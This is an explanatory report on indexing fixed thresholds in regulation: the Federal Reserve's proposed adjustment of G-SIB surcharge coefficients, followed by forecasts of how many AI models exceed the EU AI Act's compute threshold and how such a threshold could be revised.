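The Financial Services Forum and Bank Policy Institute (2026) asked the Federal Reserve to divide the coefficients by 1.91 instead of 1.2. The eight banks are the Forum's only members, and they would benefit directly. The number comes from nominal US GDP, which rose from $16.4 trillion at the end of 2012 to $31.4 trillion at the end of 2025. Campbell and colleagues compare the average surcharges for 2026 under each option:

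| Treatment of the coefficients | Average surcharge |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.7% |
| The Federal Reserve's proposal | 2.3% |
| Full adjustment for nominal GDP | 1.7% |
| Method 1 alone, for comparison | 1.4% |

For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets and an average surcharge, the proposal would reduce the surcharge by $4 billion, and the full adjustment would reduce it by $10 billion.

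The trade groups' best argument is that the proposal treats past and future growth inconsistently. If growth in line with GDP should not raise a score after 2027, it is hard to see why it should have done so before 2019. They calculate that nominal GDP grew by about 34% between the end of 2012 and the end of 2019, and the proposal does not adjust for this. They also warn that the one-time cut reflects data up to the end of 2024, but the index counts only growth after the rule takes effect, so any growth in between would stay in the scores permanently.

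The Federal Reserve responds that the two scores moved together until 2019, so there was no earlier divergence to correct. It says the difference is also about 20 percentage points if the comparison begins at the end of 2014. The choice of base year therefore barely changes the result on its measure.

The choice of measure matters more. The trade groups' figures imply that nominal GDP grew by about 43% between the end of 2019 and the end of 2025, so a GDP adjustment would be about 1.4 instead of 1.2 even with the Federal Reserve's base year. Moving the base year back to 2012 raises it to 1.91.

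Campbell and colleagues calculate that the Method 2 size score of a US bank with a constant share of the global total would have risen by 29% between the 2012–13 average and the end of 2024. The sample's total exposures grew by about 66% in euros over that period, but by much less in dollars because the euro fell from the $1.335 used in the formula to about $1.04.

| Measure of growth | Period | Coefficients divided by |
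|---|---|---|
| Method 2 scores compared with Method 1 scores | End of 2019 to end of 2024 | 1.2 |
| Total exposures of the global sample, in dollars (size only) | 2012–13 average to end of 2024 | 1.29 |
| Nominal US GDP | End of 2019 to end of 2025 | about 1.4 |
| Nominal US GDP | End of 2012 to end of 2025 | 1.91 |

This weakens the case for 1.91. Campbell and colleagues praise the Basel approach because growth that all banks share leaves their scores unchanged. But that approach would reduce the size coefficient by a factor of 1.29, and the other coefficients by different amounts. The 1.91 figure is justified only if a bank should be compared with the US economy rather than with other banks. Its starting date is also slightly too early, because the original coefficients average the figures for 2012 and 2013.

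Better Markets objected to the cut for different reasons. In the group's comment letter, Basil (2026) questions whether 1.2 came from analysis, and quotes testimony to Congress on 4 June 2026 by Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. Bowman said that starting in 2019 was a "compromise" that helped win over other members of the Board. She said many of them thought the 2019 level of capital was about right, and that going back to 2015 would have lowered requirements to "a level that some were uncomfortable with".

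The published calculation is still arithmetically correct, because the scores did diverge by about that much. But the testimony is hard to reconcile with the Federal Reserve's statement that an earlier start would give the same 20 points. If the Board had been considering only that measure, going back to 2015 would have lowered requirements by about the same amount. The Board was probably also considering a measure such as GDP, for which the base year makes a large difference.

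Basil also criticises the range of options the Federal Reserve considers in its economic analysis. There are three alternatives: indexing to inflation since 2015, updating the coefficients with global totals, and cutting them by 40% to match the growth of a "reference bank". According to Basil, all three lead to lower capital requirements than the current rule, and the Federal Reserve does not use any of them to test whether requirements should rise.

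### Whether growth with GDP leaves the risk unchanged

Indexing to nominal GDP rests on the assumption that a bank does not become more dangerous if it grows no faster than the economy. This assumption is easier to defend when the growth comes from inflation than when it is real.

If all prices double and nothing else changes, a bank's balance sheet doubles in dollars, but its failure would do no more damage than before. A fixed dollar coefficient would wrongly treat the bank as twice as important. But inflation is only part of nominal growth. The trade groups put nominal growth between 2012 and 2019 at 34% and real growth at about 19%, which implies that prices rose by about 13%.

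The argument for indexing to real growth is that a larger economy can absorb a larger failure. The government can raise more tax revenue to pay for a rescue, other banks can take over more customers, and the same loss is a smaller share of national income. If the damage depends mainly on a bank's size relative to the economy, its score should stay the same when both grow at the same rate.

By this standard, the eight banks have probably become less important. Their Method 2 scores rose by 3.4% a year between 2019 and 2024, while nominal US GDP grew by about 5% a year between 2012 and 2025. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and the funding score does not rise with general growth. Libertucci and colleagues similarly found that the average G-SIB became less important relative to world GDP between 2013 and 2022.

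The argument is weaker if the bank's activities change as it grows. Basil reports that the US G-SIBs increased their lending to financial firms other than banks by more than 50% in the past year, while their other lending did not grow. The borrowers, some of them heavily in debt, include private credit funds, which lend to companies outside the banking system. Bowman told Congress that it had been very difficult to get a clear picture of where the money was going. A bank's total assets could therefore keep pace with GDP while its links to fragile firms grew much faster. Method 2 would capture some of this growth, because lending to financial institutions counts towards interconnectedness as well as size, but Basil wants the indicators to cover private credit more fully.

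The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 raises a different doubt. The US government used an emergency exception for systemic risk to protect the bank's uninsured depositors, although Basil puts the bank's Method 1 score at no more than about 19, far below the cutoff of 130. Regulators designed the original US surcharges to make the expected damage from a G-SIB's failure equal to that from the failure of a reference bank just outside the category. Basil calculates that using Silicon Valley Bank as the reference would nearly triple the Method 1 surcharges of the US G-SIBs.

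One episode is limited support for that conclusion. The government also had to deal with the failure of Signature Bank, and it may have feared a wider panic more than the loss of any single bank. But the rescue shows that officials can treat a bank as systemic even when its share of global activity is tiny. It also points to a limit of any index, which would carry the error forward if the original surcharges were too low.

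Basil also objects that indexing would conflict with the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the 2008 crisis. The act requires the Federal Reserve to seek capital requirements that rise in economic expansions and fall in contractions, but the index would lower the coefficients in an expansion and leave them unchanged in a contraction. Better Markets would accept indexing only if it were limited to 2% a year. For a bank growing by 5% a year, the fixed-coefficient part of its score would then rise by about 34% in ten years.

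The objection is right that indexing would weaken a useful response to economic expansions, though it would not reverse it. Under the current rule, a long expansion pushes up scores and surcharges even if every bank grows at the same rate as the economy. With the index, only banks that outgrow average GDP would move up. Scores could still rise somewhat in a sudden boom because the index uses a three-year average, and the index would not lower the surcharge of a bank that kept pace with the economy.

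The GDP index is therefore a reasonable approximation for a bank whose mix of business stays the same, but a poor one when growth comes from new kinds of exposure, such as the US banks' recent lending.

### The rule in December 2026

The Federal Reserve had not adopted a final rule by the start of December 2026. On 1 December, Bowman told Congress that the Fed expected to finalize the surcharge framework and a wider set of capital rules shortly, but gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Under the proposal, the changes would take effect two calendar quarters after adoption.

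Bowman also described plans to index fixed dollar thresholds in the Federal Reserve's other regulations every five years. Some of these thresholds have not changed in four decades, and Bowman said that small banks bear a disproportionate share of the burden. A separate set of capital proposals would adjust certain thresholds for consumer prices every two years. If the Federal Reserve adopts all of these plans, it will index the Method 2 coefficients every year and other thresholds every two or five years.

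The trade groups want surcharges capped at their January 2026 levels until the first increases under the new method take effect. They argue that banks could otherwise face a temporary rise based on coefficients that the Federal Reserve considers out of date. Until a final rule takes effect, the eight banks must keep calculating their Method 2 scores with global totals from 2012 and 2013.

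## Why more AI models cross a fixed compute line each year

The US bank scores with fixed coefficients rose by 18% in five years. The compute used in the largest AI training runs grows by that much in less than two months, so a fixed threshold for AI models becomes outdated much sooner.

### How fast the largest training runs grow

Most public figures on training compute come from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps a database of AI models. In 2024 it concluded that training compute had recently grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year. The factor was about 4.2 a year since 2018 for models among the ten largest at their release, and about 5 a year since 2020 for the largest language models. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still listed a growth factor of 5 a year for the largest language models.

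Training compute grows tenfold in about 1.7 years if it quadruples each year, or about 1.4 years if it grows fivefold each year. At either rate, the largest models' compute grows tenfold relative to a fixed line about every year and a half. This table starts with a line set at the training compute of the largest model.

| Time since the line was level with the largest model | Largest model compared with the line, at 4x a year | At 5x a year |
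|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 8 times | 11 times |
| 3 years | 64 times | 125 times |
| 5 years | 1,024 times | 3,125 times |

The largest AI model already exceeded the EU's compute threshold when legislators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. Google released Gemini Ultra that month, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the threshold. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 50 times the threshold.

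Training compute has grown unevenly. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Its successor was barely larger. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than the model before it. Developers also publish fewer details than they used to, so there may be larger runs that outsiders cannot measure.

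Growth in training compute could also slow because there is a practical limit to how long training runs can last. Epoch AI found that the largest runs have been getting about 40% longer each year, which accounts for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends developers will reach that limit around 2027. They would then need to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

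### Larger budgets and cheaper chips

A developer can use more training compute by spending more or by getting more compute per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of the largest training runs rises by a factor of 3.5 a year, and that chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023. Together, these rates imply that training compute grows by a factor of about 5.2 a year (3.5 × 1.49), close to the measured factor of 5. The estimates cover slightly different periods, but on these figures larger budgets explain about three quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale, and cheaper compute explains the rest.

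Cheaper compute matters more for developers whose budgets do not grow. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, training a model at 10^25 FLOP cost tens of millions of dollars in 2025. If the cost starts at $30 million and falls in proportion to gains in chip performance per dollar, it would be about $9 million after three years and less than $3 million after six. A company with a fixed budget of $10 million per training run could reach the threshold in just under three years.

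The leading companies' budgets are growing much faster than that. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This spending covers both training models and running them for customers.

A company with as much hardware as OpenAI can train many models above the line. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, to the equivalent of 1.7 million NVIDIA H100 chips at the end of 2025. A company with 1 million H100s could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once, each using about twice the compute of the EU threshold. Epoch AI also estimates that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which leaves plenty of hardware elsewhere.

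### What better algorithms change

Better algorithms make a model at a compute threshold more capable and allow a model below the threshold to match an older one above it, but they do not push a model over the threshold.

| Cause | Training compute of a developer's next model | Capability of a new model at exactly 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Larger budget | Rises | No change |
| Better price-performance | Rises for the same budget | No change |
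| Better algorithmic efficiency | No change for the same budget | Rises |

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe training as two conversions. Money buys a number of operations, which depends on hardware price-performance. Those operations then produce a certain level of model performance, which depends on algorithmic efficiency:

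performance = algorithmic efficiency(price-performance(investment))

When hardware delivers more operations per dollar, or algorithms get more performance from each operation, a given level of performance costs less and more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the "access effect". A given budget also buys better performance, which they call the "performance effect". A compute threshold applies to the number of operations, so of the two improvements, only the one in hardware affects how many models cross it.

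In one of their examples, the cost of training a system to classify images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a factor of about 200. They also cite estimates that the price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years and that the compute needed for this accuracy halved every nine months. Over four years, these rates give a factor of 4 from chips and about 40 from algorithms, or 160 in total. Only the improvement in chips would have brought more models over a compute threshold.

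For today's models, estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given performance falls vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found a factor of 2 to 6 a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 across published estimates. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined results from 38 tests into one capability scale to compare models that had no tests in common. Their estimates of efficiency gains were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

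Here is what a factor of 3 a year, near the low end of these ranges, would do at the EU threshold:

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to match the original model at 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Compute the original methods would need to match a new model at 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^26 |

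After two years, a developer could match the original model with a ninth of the compute. If the original model was just over the line, the law would presume that it had high-impact capabilities but would not presume the same of the new model, even though the two are equally capable. This is a reason to lower the threshold, although the growing number of models above it is a reason to raise it.

Efficiency gains may be smaller for small models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that efficiency improved about 3,360-fold over roughly a decade at the scale of recent large models, but perhaps only 20-fold for models at 10^16 FLOP. Most of the gain came from switching from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Progress may therefore come in large, irregular steps, and a yearly average could be misleading.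 The EU threshold is a billion times higher than 10^16 FLOP, so this finding is weak evidence about models just below the threshold.

Pilz and colleagues also explain why the largest investors tend to stay ahead as capabilities spread. Suppose one company spends 100 times as much as another, and both can use the same tenfold improvement in efficiency. The smaller company can now train a model that used to require ten times its budget, but the larger company gains by the same factor and still has 100 times the budget. Its lead grows if it increases its spending faster or keeps its best methods secret.

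Smaller developers can still catch up on tasks with a natural ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits with nearly perfect accuracy. A leading company can also release its model's parameters, which lets others use the model without paying to train it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models with publicly available parameters had trailed the best closed models by only about four months since January 2026. But many models that cross a fixed line years after it was set will be well behind the frontier, even if they are more capable than the first models to cross it.

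### Kumar and Manning's forecast

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed various compute thresholds by the end of 2028. They started with the total compute available for AI and worked out how many models of each size it could produce.

Kumar and Manning used two estimates of how fast total compute would grow. Compute used to train the models in Epoch AI's database grew by a factor of 6.3 a year between 2017 and 2023. The researcher Romeo Dean forecast growth by a factor of 3.4 a year, based on chip production, chip efficiency and the share of chips that companies would use for AI. Kumar and Manning gave Dean's forecast three times as much weight as the historical rate, which produced a median growth factor of about 4.1 a year. They acknowledge that this weighting was subjective.

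They then assumed that developers would use 40% of this compute to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to running models, research experiments and other uses.

Next, they estimated the size of the largest model. Its share of each year's training compute had varied widely. GPT-3 accounted for 46% in 2020, but the largest model of 2022 accounted for 15%. For the forecast, they drew values mostly between 5% and 50%. A smaller share leaves enough compute for more models of a similar size.

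The last step was to divide the compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, models within a factor of 10 of the largest used about 90% of the training compute, and models 10 to 100 times smaller than the largest used about 9%. Kumar and Manning found a similar pattern in each year from 2017 to 2023 and assumed it would continue. They added randomly chosen models to each size range until its compute was used up, and repeated the whole simulation 1,000 times.

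| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP: median (90% interval) | New models that year, from medians | Growth in the median | Models above 10^26 FLOP: median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | | | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 22 | 1.96 times | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 32 | 1.71 times | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 40 | 1.52 times | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 48 | 1.41 times | 81 (45–148) |

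These are cumulative totals, so they include older models that their developers may have replaced or withdrawn. Raising the line to 10^26 FLOP would roughly halve the 2028 count, but the number of models above the line would still grow. The median count above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2028 is slightly higher than the median count above 10^25 FLOP two years earlier.

Kumar and Manning checked the method by using it to reproduce the counts for 2020 to 2023 at three thresholds. All the actual counts fell within the method's 90% intervals. At the end of 2023, for example, Epoch AI's database had 4 models above 10^25 FLOP, and the method gave a median of 4 and an interval of 0 to 5. The database had 19 models above 10^24 FLOP, compared with a median of 22 and an interval of 13 to 44.

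This support is weaker than it seems, because Kumar and Manning built the method with data from the same years and the intervals are wide enough to include quite different outcomes. The count for the end of 2024 is a somewhat better test, because they did not fit the method to that year's data, although they did set the size of the largest 2024 model to its estimated value. The method gave 23 models above 10^25, and Epoch AI had found 24.

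The results also depend on the assumptions. Kumar and Manning reran the forecast with different ones, and the median for the end of 2028 ranged from 137 to 359:

| Change in assumption | Median number above 10^25 FLOP, end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| Main forecast | 165 |
| The largest model tends to use a bigger share of training compute | 137 |
| Historical growth gets half the weight instead of a quarter | 195 |
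| Developers use 70% to 90% of compute for training | 221 |
| Smaller models get a much larger share of training compute | 359 |

The last change is one way to correct for smaller models missing from the database. With that change, the interval is 205 to 637, so the main forecast's upper limit of 306 does not cover all the uncertainty.

### Why growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential

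In the forecast, more models cross the line each year than the year before, but the total grows by a smaller percentage each year. The total reaches 165 by the end of 2028. It would reach 111 if it kept rising by 22 a year, as it does in 2025, and about 340 if it kept multiplying by 1.96 a year.

The reason is how compute is divided among models of different sizes. Each order of magnitude gets about a tenth as much compute as the one above it, but its models are also about a tenth as large, so it contains roughly the same number of models. Kumar and Manning's figures for 2023, combined with a typical model size for each range, imply enough compute for about 8 models in the top order of magnitude and 7 in the next.

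The number of new models above a fixed line in a given year is then roughly:

models per order of magnitude × orders of magnitude between the line and the largest model

If the largest model's compute grows 4.1-fold a year, its distance above the fixed line increases by about 0.6 orders of magnitude each year. Kumar and Manning's median forecast has about 15 new models a year within one order of magnitude of the largest. The number of new models above the line should therefore rise by about 9 each year (15 × 0.6). The forecast is close to this, with 22, 32, 40 and 48 new models in successive years.

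When the number of models crossing the line each year rises by a steady amount, the total above the line grows roughly with the square of time. This growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential, even though training compute grows exponentially.

By the same calculation, the count would keep rising even if the largest models stopped growing. A largest model of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is about 1.7 orders of magnitude above the EU threshold. At 15 models a year for each order of magnitude, developers would still add about 25 models a year, and the total would rise at a constant rate.

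### How many models are already over the line

Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 has 33 publicly announced models that it estimates used at least 10^25 FLOP. The first was GPT-4, in March 2023. Epoch AI thought another 22 models were probably below the line but could not confidently rule them out.

The uncertainty comes from how Epoch AI estimates compute. If a developer publishes the size of a model and its training data, or the chips and time used to train it, Epoch AI can calculate compute fairly directly. Otherwise, it often estimates compute from the model's test scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, Epoch AI used test scores to estimate that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was trained with 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If that estimate is 2.2 times too high, the true figure is about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, and the model is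 below the line.

Two 2026 posts from Tech Jacks Solutions give conflicting totals for the number of models above the EU AI Act's systemic-risk threshold, and both attribute their figures to Epoch AI. *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* gives 12 for April, and *Models Above EU AI Act Systemic Risk Threshold Have More Than Doubled* gives over 30 for May.

Epoch AI had already counted more than 30 models by June 2025, so 12 cannot be the total for April 2026. Twelve may be the number of developers, because the 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from 12 companies. The figure of more than 30 matches Epoch AI's count from a year earlier and is best read as a minimum. The two posts are therefore not evidence that the number of models doubled in a month.

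The number in December 2026 is probably much higher than 33. Epoch AI counted about two new models a month above the line during 2024. If that rate had continued after June 2025, there would now be about 70. This rough extrapolation is close to Kumar and Manning's median of 77 for the end of 2026 and well within their interval of 51 to 119.

### Other forecasts

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) focuses on the higher line of 10^26 FLOP. It first projects the size of the largest training run from investment, price-performance and training length. It then projects the number of notable models each year and uses historical patterns to estimate how many will be close in size to the largest. Notable models are highly cited, widely used, historically important, expensive to train or the best at a recognised test.

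| Date | Kumar and Manning: median above 10^26 FLOP | Epoch AI: median above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 7 | about 10 |
| End of 2026 | 24 | about 30 |
| End of 2027 | 47 | about 80 |
| End of 2029 | | over 200 |

The two forecasts are close for 2026 but diverge afterwards. Both rely on Epoch AI's database, so they are not fully independent. Epoch AI also gives a conservative scenario, in which investment levels off after companies finish the data centres already under construction, and an aggressive one, in which investors expect AI to automate much of the economy. By the start of 2030, there are 61 models above 10^26 in the conservative scenario, 235 in the median and 528 in the aggressive scenario.

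Epoch AI also finds that the number of models above 10^26 FLOP grows more slowly than exponentially. This is partly because its forecast limits the total number of notable models, which grows by 18% a year in the median scenario. At first, only a few of each year's models exceed 10^26 FLOP. By 2030, that is an average amount of training compute, and the number of models that cross the line each year cannot exceed the number of notable models released.

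A study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gives a far wider range. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) forecasts the cumulative number of models above 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, with estimates from 25 to 2,007.

The low end was out of date almost immediately, because Epoch AI had already counted more than 30 models. The high end would have required developers to release well over 100 models a month, compared with about two a month in 2024.

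Hardware alone does not rule out such a number. OpenAI's share of the world's compute alone, 1.7 million H100 chips, could perform about 2 × 10^28 operations in a year at 40% of maximum speed. That is enough for about 2,000 training runs of exactly 10^25 FLOP. But companies use most of their compute to serve customers, run experiments and train much larger models. The number of models above the line therefore depends heavily on how companies use their hardware, which is harder to predict than how much they own.

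### What the counts leave out

None of these figures is a count of the models the AI Act covers, because they omit some covered models and include some that the Act doesn't cover.

Epoch AI can count only models that developers have announced, so it misses any that a company uses internally without telling the public. It also misses many smaller models. In 2025, it knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them met its criteria for notable models.

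This matters little for models near the frontier, which usually attract enough attention to qualify. But if Kumar and Manning's forecast is right, the largest models in 2028 will use about 1,000 times as much compute as the 10^25 FLOP line. Epoch AI warns that there could be at least four times as many models that far below the frontier as it projects. Missing models will therefore probably cause more error as the line gets older.

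Companies often train an existing model further and release the result under a new name. Epoch AI generally counts only the original training run. Its projections count the Chinese developer DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model, because DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further. Kumar and Manning also leave out changes that other companies make to a model before offering it to their own customers. If regulators treated some modified versions as new models, the Act could cover considerably more models.

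**Models outside the Act's scope.** The counts include models worldwide, but the Act does not apply to a model offered only in China, for example. Kumar and Manning also note that the Act covers only general-purpose models, and that it is unclear whether these include image and video generators. Three of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3, generate video.

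The rules could also reduce the number of models above the line, because a developer might keep a model just below 10^25 FLOP to avoid the extra duties, or decide not to offer a larger one in the EU. Neither Kumar and Manning nor Epoch AI tried to include these responses in their forecasts.

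## What an AI threshold should hold constant

Regulators could lower the EU's compute threshold as algorithms improve or raise it as more models cross it. Which they should do depends on what they want the threshold to hold constant.

### Three aims for one line

A regulator might want the threshold to mark a constant level of capability, so that it can examine every later model with the same abilities as a model just above 10^25 FLOP today. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach those abilities, so the threshold has to fall.

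The regulator might instead want to hold rank constant, so that the threshold always captures the leading models of the day. Those models use more compute every year, so the threshold has to rise with them. Erben and colleagues favour this aim in their study for the Joint Research Centre, and would use compute thresholds to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a specific level of capability.

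The third aim is a constant caseload, which also usually means raising the line. Suppose a regulator has the staff to examine 20 new models a year. Kumar and Manning forecast about 15 new models a year in each order of magnitude of compute, so a line that captures 20 models would be about 22 times below the largest model. The line has to rise as the largest model grows, or if developers release more models of each size. With 20 models per order of magnitude, the line would have to rise to 10 times below the largest model, even if the largest model had stopped growing. The line could fall if developers released fewer models or the regulator hired more staff.

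The first two aims diverge quickly. This example starts with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and that the compute of the largest models grows by a factor of 4.5 a year, the middle of Epoch AI's range of 4 to 5.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line that holds capability constant | 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
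| Line that holds rank constant | 10^25 | 4.5 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^26 | 9.1 × 10^26 |
| Rank line divided by capability line | 1 | 13.5 | 182 | about 2,500 |

The gap between the capability line and the rank line grows by a factor of 13.5 each year (3 × 4.5). Leaving the threshold at 10^25 is a poor compromise, because after three years it is 27 times too high to hold capability constant and 91 times too low to hold rank constant. At 15 models per order of magnitude, the capability line would by then cover about 50 more new models a year than the rank line, and probably more, because the available counts miss many small models.

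In the three years from the political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023 to December 2026, the largest known model grew only tenfold, from about 5 × 10^25 FLOP for Gemini Ultra to about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4. Developers may have trained larger models without disclosing their size. A threshold that kept the same distance from the largest known model would now be at 10^26. One that followed the trend of 4.5-fold growth a year would be at 9.1 × 10^26, above every training run that Epoch AI knows of. With tenfold growth, the gap between the two aims would be about 270-fold instead of 2,500-fold.

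### How fast capability gets cheaper

The capability line depends on an estimate of algorithmic efficiency, which researchers have to infer by comparing models. Epoch AI combines the trend in capability scores with data on how much compute developers used for each model, then estimates statistically how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better software.

An invented example shows the principle. Suppose ten times as much compute adds 10 points to a model's score, and a model trained a year later with the same compute scores 5 points higher. A year of better algorithms is then worth half an order of magnitude of compute, or a factor of about 3.2:

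yearly efficiency gain = 10^(points gained per year at equal compute ÷ points gained from ten times the compute)

Because the ratio is an exponent, a modest error in it has a large effect on the factor. If the later model scored 8 points higher instead of 5, the factor would be 6.3.

The best recent evidence gives a range, not a single number. The estimates cited earlier run from 2 to 60 times a year, and those of Ho and colleagues from 2025 were higher than older ones, so 3 may be too low. Here is the example again with other values:

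| Efficiency gain per year | Capability line after 3 years | Rank line (9.1 × 10^26) divided by capability line |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10^24 | about 730 |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^23 | about 2,500 |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^22 | about 20,000 |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10^19 | about 20 million |

The last row is not realistic. A single A100 chip running at its rated speed would cross that threshold in less than two days, and nobody is known to have matched the leading models of 2023 with so little training compute. A factor of 60 may describe progress on one task or over a short period, but it cannot have held for three years. The row for a factor of 6 is more plausible and gives a gap of about eight times the original figure. Even that threshold might fall more slowly in practice, since efficiency seems to have improved less for small models.

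There are signs that progress sped up in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses data OpenAI published on the loss of 13 of its models. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, in this case OpenAI's own code. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

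If better algorithms caused much of this, estimates based on older models are too low. But loss also falls when developers use more compute, and we cannot separate the two causes using the loss figures alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also reports that OpenAI acknowledges it tested on a small amount of text, and that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

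Another complication is that developers can improve a model a good deal after pre-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They suggest that regulators could allow for future improvements with a safety margin of about one order of magnitude. A regulator worried about what models at 10^25 FLOP can do today would then set the threshold at 10^24 FLOP.

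In principle, a regulator could build these gains into the unit of measurement. "Effective compute" is a model's training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. If efficiency triples each year, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP two years after that date has an effective compute of 9 × 10^24 FLOP. A fixed threshold in effective compute would hold capability constant without revision. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute for now, because researchers have not agreed on which performance test to use or when to apply it. Outsiders would also need confidential information from the developer to check the result.

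A threshold could also use a direct measure of capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity, which is another way of expressing loss. Developers would set common limits, based partly on perplexity, and not cross them until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Kaplan (2026) replied in December with Anthropic's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but objected that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. The omission matters because OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as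 a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support such a limit as one measure among several, but warn that developers could game it. For example, a very capable model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity and so appear extremely weak. Perplexity could therefore supplement a legal threshold based on compute, but would be a poor replacement for it.

### What else should move the line

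Capability is itself a stand-in for risk, and the same capability can become more or less dangerous over time. Heim and Koessler discuss several developments that could justify moving a compute threshold.

| Development | Effect | Direction of the line |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators learn that models near the line pose little risk | Less need for precaution | Up |
| Algorithms improve | Models at the line become more capable | Down |
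| Society adapts, or AI helps defenders more than attackers | The same capability does less harm | Up |
| Attackers become more numerous or more skilled | The same capability does more harm | Down |
| Chips deliver more compute per dollar | More small developers reach the line | Up, if regulators accept more risk |

Heim and Koessler put better knowledge of models' risks first among the reasons to change a threshold. Regulators cover today's models because the models might be dangerous, though nobody has shown that they are. If evaluations find little risk, the threshold can rise to cover only models that nobody understands yet. If they find serious risk, the same reasoning would keep the threshold where it is or lower it.

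The balance between offence and defence is harder to predict. A model that finds flaws in software helps criminals who want to exploit the flaws and companies that want to repair them. If companies repair them faster, society can tolerate more capable models than before. In compute terms:

yearly change in the line = yearly growth in the capability that society can safely handle ÷ yearly efficiency gain

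Suppose efficiency triples each year. If society could safely handle a doubling of effective compute (compute adjusted for efficiency) each year, the threshold should fall by a third each year, from 10^25 FLOP to about 3 × 10^24 after three years. If society could handle a quadrupling, the threshold should rise by a third each year, to about 2.4 × 10^25. Nobody has a reliable measure of how fast society adapts, so the formula mainly shows how much the threshold depends on that rate.

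If more attackers learned to use AI while defences stayed the same, the threshold would have to fall faster than efficiency improved. Heim and Koessler go too far in concluding that efficiency gains set an upper limit on how fast it may need to fall, since their own list includes changes that make a given capability more dangerous.

They also see algorithmic efficiency as a possible reason to raise the threshold, because start-ups and academics would otherwise have to take on the extra duties. But better algorithms do not push anyone over a fixed threshold, so they would bring small developers into scope only if the regulator lowered the threshold to hold capability constant.

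Cheaper chips do push small developers over a fixed threshold. Article 51(3) of the AI Act directs the Commission to update its threshold for developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Heim and Koessler object that cheaper computing does not make a model trained with 10^25 operations more dangerous. It changes how many developers can afford such a model, and they suspect that the article's wording reflects a misunderstanding. They also criticise the article for leaving out two of the most important considerations, better knowledge of risk and changes in society.

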